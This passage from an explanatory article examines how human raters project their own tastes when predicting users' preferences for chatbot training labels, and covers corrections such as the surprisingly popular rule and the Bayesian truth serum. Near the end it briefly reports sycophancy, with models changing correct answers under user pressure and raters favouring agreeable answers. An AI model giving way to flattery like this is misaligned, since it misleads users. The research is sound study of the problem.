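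As the pool of raters grows, their average quirk shrinks toward zero. With 100 raters, it is typically a tenth the size of one rater's quirk. The shared bias doesn't depend on the number of raters, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

Suppose 40 per cent of users and 70 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B, and w is 0.5. Each rater estimates the percentage of users who prefer A. Her own judgement counts as 100 if she prefers A and 0 if she prefers B. Raters who prefer A will say 70 per cent (half of 40 plus half of 100), and those who prefer B will say 20 per cent (half of 40 plus half of 0). The average is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55 per cent. Most users prefer B, but the average estimate is that most prefer A.

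Raters rarely give percentages, though. If each one just picks the response she thinks most users prefer, her label can depend on her own taste even when w is small:

| w | Average percentage that raters state for A | Share of labels for A if raters pick a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

The average percentage favours the wrong response only when w is above a third, but the labels favour it once w passes a sixth, because a rater who likes A then makes a prediction above 50 per cent. Beyond that point, the labels match what the raters would have chosen for themselves, as if they had projected completely.

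Labels can also split 55 to 45 in favour of A, for instance if raters follow their own taste half of the time and otherwise choose as a random user would. Adding labels then makes the majority more likely to favour A, which is the wrong answer. The probability is 63 per cent with 11 labels, 84 per cent with 101, and 99.9 per cent with 1,001. A reward model fitted to these labels would score A about 0.20 points higher than B, whereas one fitted to the users' own choices would score B about 0.41 points higher.

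### Bias, correlated errors and variance

Amin and colleagues give a general formula for the error that remains after averaging k predictions of the same group's judgement:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V ÷ k

Bias is the average error across all possible raters, V is the variance of individual raters' errors around that average, and γ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. Only the last term falls as k rises. The middle term sets a floor because correlated errors don't fully cancel out. For example, raters from the same office may all have read the same misleading article about users. A taste shared by the entire pool counts as bias, while errors shared only by the raters who happen to take part count as correlation.

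In the 55 per cent example, the bias is 15 percentage points. Individual predictions are either 70 or 20 per cent, so V is 525 squared points. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for independent raters and for raters whose errors correlate at 0.2.

| Predictions averaged | Typical error if γ = 0 | Typical error if γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 points | 27.4 points |
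| 5 | 18.2 points | 20.3 points |
| 10 | 16.7 points | 19.3 points |
| 100 | 15.2 points | 18.3 points |

Averaging five independent raters gives a much smaller typical error than using one, but adding another 95 reduces it by only three more points. If the developer could remove the bias instead, ten independent raters would have a typical error of about 7 points.

Amin and colleagues divide bias further, into a mistaken picture of who is in the group and distortions in turning that picture into a judgement. They count projection among the distortions. For example, an older annotator asked how Gen Z would judge the word "slay" may picture the group wrongly because she thinks mostly of the few young people she knows. She may also project, by applying her own norms and reading the word as violent.

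They expect the two kinds of error to point in the same direction when people judge for a group they don't belong to. A man who estimates how many women would object to a remark may know few of the women who would mind most, and may also be less easily offended himself. If each lowers his estimate by 10 points, his estimate will be 20 points too low. His squared error is then 400, twice the 200 he would have if the errors were separate and their squares were added.

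### An experiment with predicted toxicity ratings

To test their account, Amin and colleagues reused Duan and colleagues' 120 online comments and added a third group of 97 non-binary people. Some rated the comments for themselves, while others estimated what percentage of non-binary people would find each comment toxic. As in the original study, nobody did both.

| Average number of people per comment | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
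|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the comment for themselves | 54.8 | 54.2 | 15.2 |
| Predicted their own group's ratings | 8.4 | 7.6 | 3.5 |

The first row contains the target judgements. The target for non-binary people is imprecise because a percentage based on 15 people has a margin of error of up to 25 points, compared with about 13 for women and men. Some of the apparent error in predictions for this group therefore comes from the target.

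Amin and colleagues then simulated smaller and larger labelling budgets. They randomly drew one to ten predictions per comment, averaged them, compared the average with the target, and repeated this 1,000 times.

The underestimate of toxicity described earlier is an average across all comments. Duan and colleagues had noticed that people underestimated toxicity for comments that most of the group found toxic and overestimated it for the rest. People who are unsure and stay near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern without projecting anything. This pattern is compatible with an overall underestimate if the underestimates were larger than the overestimates, but the average hides much of the error. If predictions are 20 points too low on half of the comments and 10 too high on the other half, they are only 5 points too low on average, although every prediction is off by at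 least 10.

The larger errors in predictions about the other gender could come from a mistaken picture of the group and a projected standard reinforcing each other, or from a single large error of either kind. Both explanations fit equally well because the experiment doesn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

Adding annotators reduced the error quickly at first, but it soon levelled off. Amin and colleagues interpret this plateau as a sign that people's errors are correlated as well as biased, but their procedure can't show the correlation. It samples each prediction independently from the pool already collected, so the random part of the error keeps falling in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of predictions averaged. The average error of the people who judged each comment remains. Since there were only about eight of them, that error partly reflects who happened to take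 part, and a larger pool might level off lower. The plateau is still good evidence that averaging leaves a substantial error.

The cause of that error is harder to establish because no annotator gave both their own judgement and a predicted one. The underestimate could come from projection, from a shared belief that people are hard to offend, or from hedging.

One of the paper's further tests does bear on projection. For each comment, Amin and colleagues compared the actual difference between women's and men's toxicity rates with the difference people predicted. Suppose men predict women's ratings, women predict men's, and both project with the same weight. Each side then pulls its prediction toward its own group's view, which gives:

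predicted difference = (1 − 2w) × actual difference

The predicted differences correlated positively with the actual ones, at 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.49. If w were above 0.5, the predicted differences would tend to point in the opposite direction to the actual ones, so these annotators probably didn't rely mainly on their own reactions.

A stereotype could also have produced this result. Half of the comments attacked women and half attacked men, so someone who assumes that people are more bothered by attacks on their own gender would often get the direction right. If annotators also exaggerated that difference, w could be above 0.5 and the correlation would still be positive.

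### The comparison with language models

Amin and colleagues gave the same prediction task to language models. For all three groups, a single estimate from each of three GPT models was more accurate than one person's prediction. The models' estimates had less bias and varied much less. Some overestimated toxicity, possibly because of safety training.

For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is less accurate than it sounds, because if women are evenly split on a comment, the percentage on either side in a random sample of four women will typically be off by 25 points.

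A model's estimates can also become more consistent while their bias grows. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 3 model (12 billion parameters) before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards, repeated estimates varied about 33 times less, but the average error for women's views grew from 0.9 to 9.8 percentage points. Someone who judged each version by how well its repeated estimates agreed would have preferred the one with the larger bias. That would still have been the right choice for a single estimate, because the trained version's lower variation outweighed its bias.

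Models that reason step by step sometimes answered a different question from the one they were given. For a comment calling men trash, Qwen3 32B estimated that 42 per cent of non-binary people would find it toxic, reasoning that they were not the target. The actual figure was 89 per cent. The model had applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. A rater may make a similar mistake by judging which response is better by her own standard when asked which one users prefer.

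People were still better than the models at predicting how non-binary people's views differed from men's. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for several of the models. A model can be accurate on average by learning what most people find toxic, yet miss how a smaller group's views differ.

### When the pool's taste differs from the users'

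Under the averaging formula, projection shifts the result by w times the gap between the pool's average judgement and the users'. It changes the winner only if this shift moves the users' share across 50 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know how much annotators' judgements differ from those of the users they label for. The best evidence again comes from ratings of offensive language.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 Americans rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. With gender, age and education controlled for, Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.49 points higher than people aged 25 to 29 did. Women's and men's ratings did not differ reliably.

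Suppose an all-White pool predicts Black readers' ratings with a w of 0.5. The predictions will be about 0.14 points too low on average. This error is small on a five-point scale, but it is in the same direction across thousands of comments, so it will change the labels of many that lie near the cut-off. An all-male pool's predictions of women's ratings would have almost no overall shift, but they could still be too high or too low for particular kinds of comment.

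Individual annotators agreed poorly in this study, with an alpha of 0.29, but their average ratings correlated at 0.67 with the comments' existing scores from an earlier dataset called Ruddit. This is the reverse of the example with a kappa of 0.8, because averaging cancelled out much of the individual disagreement.

Pei and Jurgens also found that the Ruddit scores correlated at 0.66 with White annotators' average ratings but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. They infer that White annotators probably produced the original scores. But the gap may instead reflect how many ratings went into each average. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a representative sample perhaps six would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of six noisy ratings is much more reliable than a single rating. With an alpha of 0.29, this difference in reliability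 alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if both groups rated comments the same way. The differences in the groups' average ratings are better evidence that they judge differently.

Other datasets show similarly important gaps, but not always in the same direction. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) divides the annotators of a large set of Wikipedia comments into two groups, once for each of several demographic characteristics. Across these groups, the share of comments marked as toxic ranged from 11.8 to 16.9 per cent.

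Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. In Pei and Jurgens's data, by contrast, older people gave higher ratings, and non-binary people gave lower ones than men. The two studies used different comments and questions, so a developer can't apply an age correction from one study to another task.

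The direction can even change within a single dataset. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares annotators who belong to the group a comment targets with annotators who don't. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. The paper suggests that outsiders may have become especially alert to harm against the latter groups in the United States. If so, some of them may have been answering for the targeted group when they appeared to give their own judgement.

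An unrepresentative pool of raters can look representative when gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If outsiders rate half of the comments 10 points too low and the other half 10 points too high, their overall average will match the members'. Similarly, raters of chatbot answers might prefer shorter answers than users do to medical questions and longer ones to cooking questions. Their average preference for length could match the users', but a chatbot trained on their labels would learn to give medical answers that are too short and cooking answers that are too long.

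Recruiting raters who match the users in age, race and gender may not remove a shared bias either. Someone who reads hundreds of chatbot responses a week may grow tired of long ones, whatever her background. If most of her colleagues feel the same way, the raters will agree with one another but still prefer shorter answers than the users do.

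## How to reduce or correct projection

A developer who wants to know what users prefer can ask the users instead of the raters. Users report their own judgements rather than predicting someone else's, so they can't project. When users are hard to reach, the developer has to rely on raters' predictions, and can try either to improve them or to correct them afterwards.

### Asking the users themselves

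In the earlier example, 40 per cent of users and 70 per cent of raters preferred response A. With a projection weight w of 0.5, the raters estimated on average that 55 per cent of users preferred it. That is 15 points too high, and adding raters doesn't help. A random sample of users choosing for themselves has no such bias. Its typical error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n) for n users, which is 14.8 points for 11 users, so 11 users would give a better estimate than any number of these raters.

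Raters can still be good value on a small budget because each one states a percentage, which carries more information than a single choice. In this example, one rater's estimate has a typical error of 27 points, about the same as a sample of three users. But ten raters together are only about as accurate as a sample of nine users. This fits Duan and colleagues' results for toxic comments.

The developer has to ask users about their own preferences. A nurse asked "Which response would nurses prefer?" can still project her taste onto other nurses.

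Paying users for agreeing with one another has a similar effect. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of paying people for honest answers that nobody can check. The simplest rewards people whose answers match. Suppose someone labelling a picture recognises an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that anyone else will, she earns more by writing "lynx". Users who are paid for matching each other will likewise guess what most users prefer. The false consensus effect makes their answers more honest, because people who assume that most others share their view expect to earn the most by reporting it, but the scheme fails with users who know they are in the minority.

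Volunteers recruited from a chatbot's users may use it much more than other users do, and some groups, such as children or people in a crisis, are hard to recruit. Even users in a perfectly representative sample may prefer answers that serve them badly. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, note that people who evaluate responses often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and labels from real users would contain that preference too.

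### Changing the question

If the developer has to use raters, the easiest change is to ask them both "Which response do you prefer?" and "What percentage of users would prefer each response?" Raters can then record their own taste separately from their prediction about users. Asking both questions roughly doubles the work and may not lower w, but it lets the developer measure w and correct for it.

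Telling raters about projection is unlikely to help, because Krueger and Clement's warning barely changed their students' estimates. Asking raters to imagine a user who disagrees with them may not be enough either. Orhun and Urminsky found that people used their own ratings to estimate even the feelings of those who had made the opposite choice.

Showing raters what some users chose is more promising. Engelmann and Strobel's experiments suggest that this works best if raters can see the choices while they predict. A developer could display a few users' choices on similar pairs next to each question, rather than summarise them in a guideline document that raters have to remember. The choices have to come from a random sample of users. They also have to concern similar pairs, because users who like detailed medical answers may not want detailed recipes.

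Another approach is to change how the question describes the options. It comes from support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. According to this theory, people compare the evidence that comes to mind for one option, called its support, with the support for the alternatives:

predicted share for A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternatives)

People find less support for several alternatives when a question packs them together, as in "some other format", than when it lists them. In *Preference, projection, and packing*, Brenner and Bilgin (2011) use this effect to explain projection. They argue that people easily think of an option they like however the question describes it, so packing mostly reduces their support for the options they like less.

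Suppose a developer asks which of four formats users would choose for advice about sleep: a single sentence, a plan, a table or a list of questions. Two raters each give six units of support to their favourite format and two to each of the others. The first rater likes the single sentence. If the question offers only "a single sentence" and "some other format", her support for the other three might shrink from six units to three. The second rater likes the plan and thinks of it even when it isn't named, so her support for "some other format" shrinks only from ten units to nine.

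| Estimated share of users who would choose the single sentence | Other formats packed together | Other formats listed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who likes the single sentence | 67% | 50% |
| Rater who likes the plan | 18% | 17% |
| Gap | 48 points | 33 points |

Listing the formats reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because each rater still finds more support for her own favourite. *Support Models of Social Projection*, an abstract from the same line of research, distinguishes these two sources of projection and reports that projection fell substantially when the questions listed the less-liked options separately. It fell whether people picked a favourite or rated the options, and whether the options were attractive or unpleasant.

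Raters usually compare only two responses and see both, so there is no catch-all option like "some other format" to unpack. But a rater may still think of the response she likes less as just "the long one". Before asking for a prediction, the developer could list what each response contains, such as steps for tonight, daily habits and advice on when to see a clinician. Whether this works as well as listing separate options is unknown. Both descriptions should be equally detailed, because a fuller description of one response could make all raters think it is more popular, regardless of their own preferences.

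### Correcting the average

If raters give both their own judgement and a percentage for users, the developer can try to remove the projection afterwards. Rearranging the averaging formula from the previous section, without the raters' personal quirks, gives the share of users who prefer A:

users' share = (average prediction − w × raters' share) ÷ (1 − w)

With an average prediction of 55 per cent, a raters' share of 70 per cent and a w of 0.5, the formula gives (55 − 35) ÷ 0.5 = 40 per cent, which is the true figure. But the result depends heavily on w. If the developer wrongly sets w to 0.4, the formula gives (55 − 28) ÷ 0.6 = 45 per cent.

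| Assumed w | Corrected share of users who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 55% |
| 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 (true value) | 40% |
| 0.6 | 32.5% |
| 0.8 | −5% |

B is the users' favourite under any assumed value of w above 0.25, so a rough estimate may be enough to pick the winner. Telling a narrow preference from a strong one takes a more precise estimate, and an estimate that is too high can produce an impossible result.

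The developer can estimate w as described earlier, by comparing raters with different tastes or by changing raters' own judgements. In this example, the 50-point gap between the estimates from raters who prefer A and those from raters who prefer B gives a w of 0.5.

The developer should calculate the share of raters who prefer A from the same people who made the predictions. Suppose that by chance 75 per cent of those who label a pair prefer A, instead of the usual 70, and their average prediction is 57.5 per cent. The formula still gives 40 per cent if she uses 75 per cent as the share, but it gives 45 if she uses the usual 70.

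The formula also assumes that raters would be right about users if they didn't project. Suppose they all believe that 50 per cent of users prefer A, when 40 per cent do. Their average prediction will then be 60 per cent, and the formula will return their mistaken belief of 50. To correct that error too, the developer needs some users' own judgements.

The developer only needs users' judgements on a random subsample of pairs. If she has 10,000 pairs, she could ask 100 users to judge each of 60 pairs, which takes 6,000 judgements instead of a million. If the corrected figures for those 60 pairs are ten points too high on average, she can subtract ten points from the rest. Instead of estimating w, she could also use a regression to find which combination of predictions and raters' own judgements best matches the users' choices. With a w of 0.5 and no mistaken beliefs, the best combination is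 twice the average prediction minus the share of raters who prefer the response themselves. If the average prediction is 55% and that share is 70%, the result is 2 × 55 − 70 = 40%.

Applying the same average correction to every label can make some labels worse. If raters overestimate the popularity of short answers by 20 points on medical questions and are right about recipes, subtracting 10 points from both leaves each estimate wrong by 10 points. The subsample should therefore include enough pairs of each important kind, and the developer should test the correction on pairs not used to fit it.

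Users' judgements can also show when to overrule a majority of raters. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) used examples with known answers to train a model to recognise when the majority of a group of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, was wrong. This method and a related one gave better results than majority voting across tests on 12 datasets. A developer could similarly train a model to recognise pairs on which most raters contradict most users, for instance because one response is long but full of useful steps. This is an extrapolation, because Luo and Liu's known answers were correct categories rather than preferences.

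None of these corrections works well if raters only pick the response they think most users prefer. With a w of 0.5, every rater who likes A predicts that at least 50 per cent of users prefer A, and every rater who likes B predicts at most 50 per cent. If 70 per cent of raters like A, then 70 per cent of the labels will favour A whether 10, 40 or 90 per cent of users do. No formula can recover users' preferences from these labels, so a developer who plans to correct for projection has to collect percentages, or at least ratings, from the start.

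### The surprisingly popular rule

Raters can also predict one another's answers. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* describes a study in which researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what percentage of others would say yes. Most people wrongly said yes (the capital is Harrisburg), but the predicted percentage was even higher than the actual one. People who thought it was Philadelphia expected most others to agree, and many who knew better expected most others to get it wrong, so "no" was more common than people expected.

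The rule is to choose the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds its average predicted share. If 60 per cent of people choose A but the average prediction for A is 70 per cent, then B has 40 per cent of the votes against a predicted 30 per cent, so B is the surprisingly popular answer even though A has more votes.

Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy introduced the rule in their 2017 paper, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They tested it on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' diagnoses and on art prices. Across these subjects, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote.

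McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, use two possible worlds to explain why the method works, one where A is correct and one where B is. Everyone considers the two worlds equally likely and receives a private clue. In their example, 80 per cent of people get a clue favouring A if A is correct, and 70 per cent do if B is correct. People vote for the answer their clue favours, so A wins the vote in both worlds.

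We can tell which world it is by comparing the actual vote with people's predictions. By Bayes's rule, someone whose clue favours A thinks there is a 53 per cent chance that A is correct, and predicts that 75.3 per cent of people will vote for A. Someone whose clue favours B puts that chance at 40 per cent and predicts 74 per cent. The average prediction is about 75 per cent in either world, so A is correct if its actual share of the vote is above that, at 80 per cent, and B is correct if A's share is below it, at 70 per cent. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the general result that, with two worlds and two clues, the average prediction always lies between the shares that the two worlds would produce.

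In this model, people's answers and predictions are related only because both come from the same clue. Projection would weaken the rule. If everyone assumed that all others would vote as they did, the 70 per cent who voted for A would predict 100 per cent for A, and the rest would predict zero. The average prediction would be 70 per cent, the same as the actual vote, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. The rule also adds nothing if people have no idea what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT News that if people guess at random, so that the predictions split evenly, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's.

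The rule is harder to apply to rankings, such as those that InstructGPT's contractors produced, because using it directly would require a prediction for every possible order. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways and nine in 362,880. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) looks for ways to collect less information. It suggests that researchers who have to choose between more detailed votes and more detailed predictions may do better to collect the predictions.

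### Paying for honest answers with the Bayesian truth serum

Prelec had proposed a related method of payment in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. Her score has two parts, which Mytsyk and colleagues set out as follows, with equal weight on each:

score = ln(actual share of her answer ÷ predicted share of her answer) + sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(her predicted share ÷ actual share)]

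The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose again that 60 per cent choose A, and that everyone predicts that 70 per cent will. Those who chose A score ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7) = −0.15 for their answer, and those who chose B score ln(0.4 ÷ 0.3) = +0.29. Everyone also loses 0.02 because the prediction was wrong.

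Honest answers score higher only because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Suppose a user prefers the short answer, knows nothing else about other users' tastes and assumes that everyone answers honestly. As Dawes argued, she should expect two thirds of users to share her preference. She should also expect those who prefer the detailed answer to predict that only one third prefer the short one. She should therefore expect others to predict, on average, that about 56 per cent of users prefer the short answer, which is below her own estimate of 67 per cent, so her preference should be more common than people predict. In a large group, the first part of her score will average about +0.14 if she reports her preference and −0.63 if she reports the opposite.

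If people ignored their own opinions when predicting others' opinions, they would all have the same expectations, whatever they preferred. The same answer would then look most profitable to everyone, and nobody would have a reason to report their own preference.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, call the truth serum's assumption of an infinite number of participants its biggest limitation, though later versions work with fewer. They propose methods that don't require raters to predict other people's answers. Each rater answers many similar questions and is paid according to how much her answers reveal about a colleague's. Someone who always picks the left-hand response reveals nothing and earns nothing. But if raters share a taste for short answers, one rater's choices reveal a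 lot about another's, so the method would reward that taste even if the developer had asked what users would prefer.

Lehmann describes the practical evidence that such payments make people more truthful as "limited and generally weak". He blames the payments' complexity, since an incentive can't work if people don't understand how to earn the money. He doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business, and says that when the truth is available, comparing answers with it directly is better.

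When raters predict users' preferences, the developer can usually check the predictions against users' actual choices, though collecting those choices costs money. The developer could collect them for one pair in 20 and pay raters according to the squared error of their predictions on those pairs, without revealing in advance which pairs they are. A rater who wants to maximize her average earnings should then give her best estimate every time, because any pair might count. But payment won't correct a belief she sincerely holds, and Orhun and Urminsky's students projected even when they were paid for accuracy.

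### Why a correct answer differs from a preference

The surprisingly popular rule is designed to find a factual answer. McCoy and Prelec leave preferences out of their model and assume that people vote for the answer they think is most likely to be correct. The rule can fail badly on questions of taste.

Suppose 60 per cent of users say they prefer A, but users predict on average that 70 per cent will. B is then surprisingly popular, but only because users overestimated A's popularity. A developer who followed the rule would train the chatbot to give B, which just 40 per cent of users want.

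"Which response would most users prefer?" has a correct answer, so the rule could help. A few raters who have worked in customer support might know that users prefer B and expect most other raters to say A, as in the Philadelphia question. If 60 per cent of raters say A and the average prediction is 70 per cent, the rule correctly picks B.

But if raters answer by consulting their own taste, the rule compares that taste with their guesses about one another's. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of raters prefer A, so 70 per cent say that users prefer A. If they expect only 60 per cent of their colleagues to say so, A is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it, although 60 per cent of users prefer B. If they had expected 80 per cent, the rule would have picked B by luck. The result depends on how well raters know one another's taste, not on what users prefer.

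### Predictions by language models

A developer can also ask a language model what users would prefer. Models are cheap and can predict well. In Amin and colleagues' comparison, a single estimate from each of three GPT models was more accurate than one person's prediction. But a model might project too, if its preferred response, or one that the prompt attributes to it, influences its predictions.

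Early tests found something like this. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) used the four stories that Ross and colleagues had given their students. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, all now several generations old. Each model played 40 student characters who varied in name, gender and culture. The models' free choices were of little use for a comparison. In a story about whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, three of the models chose to work alone for all 40 characters. Choi and colleagues therefore told the models which option they had chosen and asked how many people would agree.

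Every model showed a false consensus effect on three of the four stories, though the effect was generally smaller than in people. For the term paper, Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60 per cent of people would work alone when its character had chosen to work alone, and 40 per cent when its character had chosen the group. LLaMA 2's estimates were about 60 and 49 per cent, and GPT-4's were almost identical. Asking the models to reason repeatedly could reduce the effect.

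Choi and colleagues assigned the choices, so their results show that a choice stated in the prompt affects a model's estimates, but not that a model's own preference does. A model would also produce Claude's figures if it ignored the options and always estimated that 60 per cent of people agree with the character it is playing.

A developer can adapt the test to a current model by presenting the same pair of responses twice, telling the model once that it prefers A and once that it prefers B, and comparing its estimates of users' preferences. She should also ask for an estimate without assigning a preference and check it against users' own choices, because an error in one model can affect every label it produces. If earlier training on raters' labels made the model favour short answers, training the next model on its predictions could pass on the raters' preference.

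Mytsyk and colleagues instead used a model's own predictions to train it without labels from people. The model answered the same true-or-false question many times, and each time also predicted how often it would give each answer. Training rewarded it according to the truth serum's score. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. A score that didn't use the predictions had the same effect, so the predictions may not be essential. No rater can project in this procedure, but it also contains no information about users' tastes. It suits questions with a correct answer, but projection does most damage on other questions.

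### Which remedy fits which question

The best remedy depends on what the developer wants the label to record, and on whether she can collect the target judgement.

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable method | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What users prefer, when they are easy to recruit | Ask users for their own choices | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| What users prefer, across more pairs than they can judge | Collect raters' own judgements and percentage predictions, then correct them with users' choices on a random subsample | The correction may not suit every kind of pair |
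| What a group that is hard to recruit prefers | Show raters whatever choices of the group exist, describe both responses equally fully, and ask for percentages | Nobody can check most of the predictions |
| Which response is accurate | Check the facts, or use the surprisingly popular rule if nobody can | It fails if no rater has good information |
| Which response fits the company's policy | Give raters the policy and compare a sample of labels with the designers' own | The designers may disagree with one another |

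Projection is easiest to correct on policy questions, because the people whose judgement matters work for the developer and can label a few hundred pairs themselves. A language model can predict the choices of a group that is hard to recruit, but its predictions need the same checks as raters' predictions. If as few as 11 members of that group are willing to judge a pair, their own choices may be more useful than predictions from the model or the raters.
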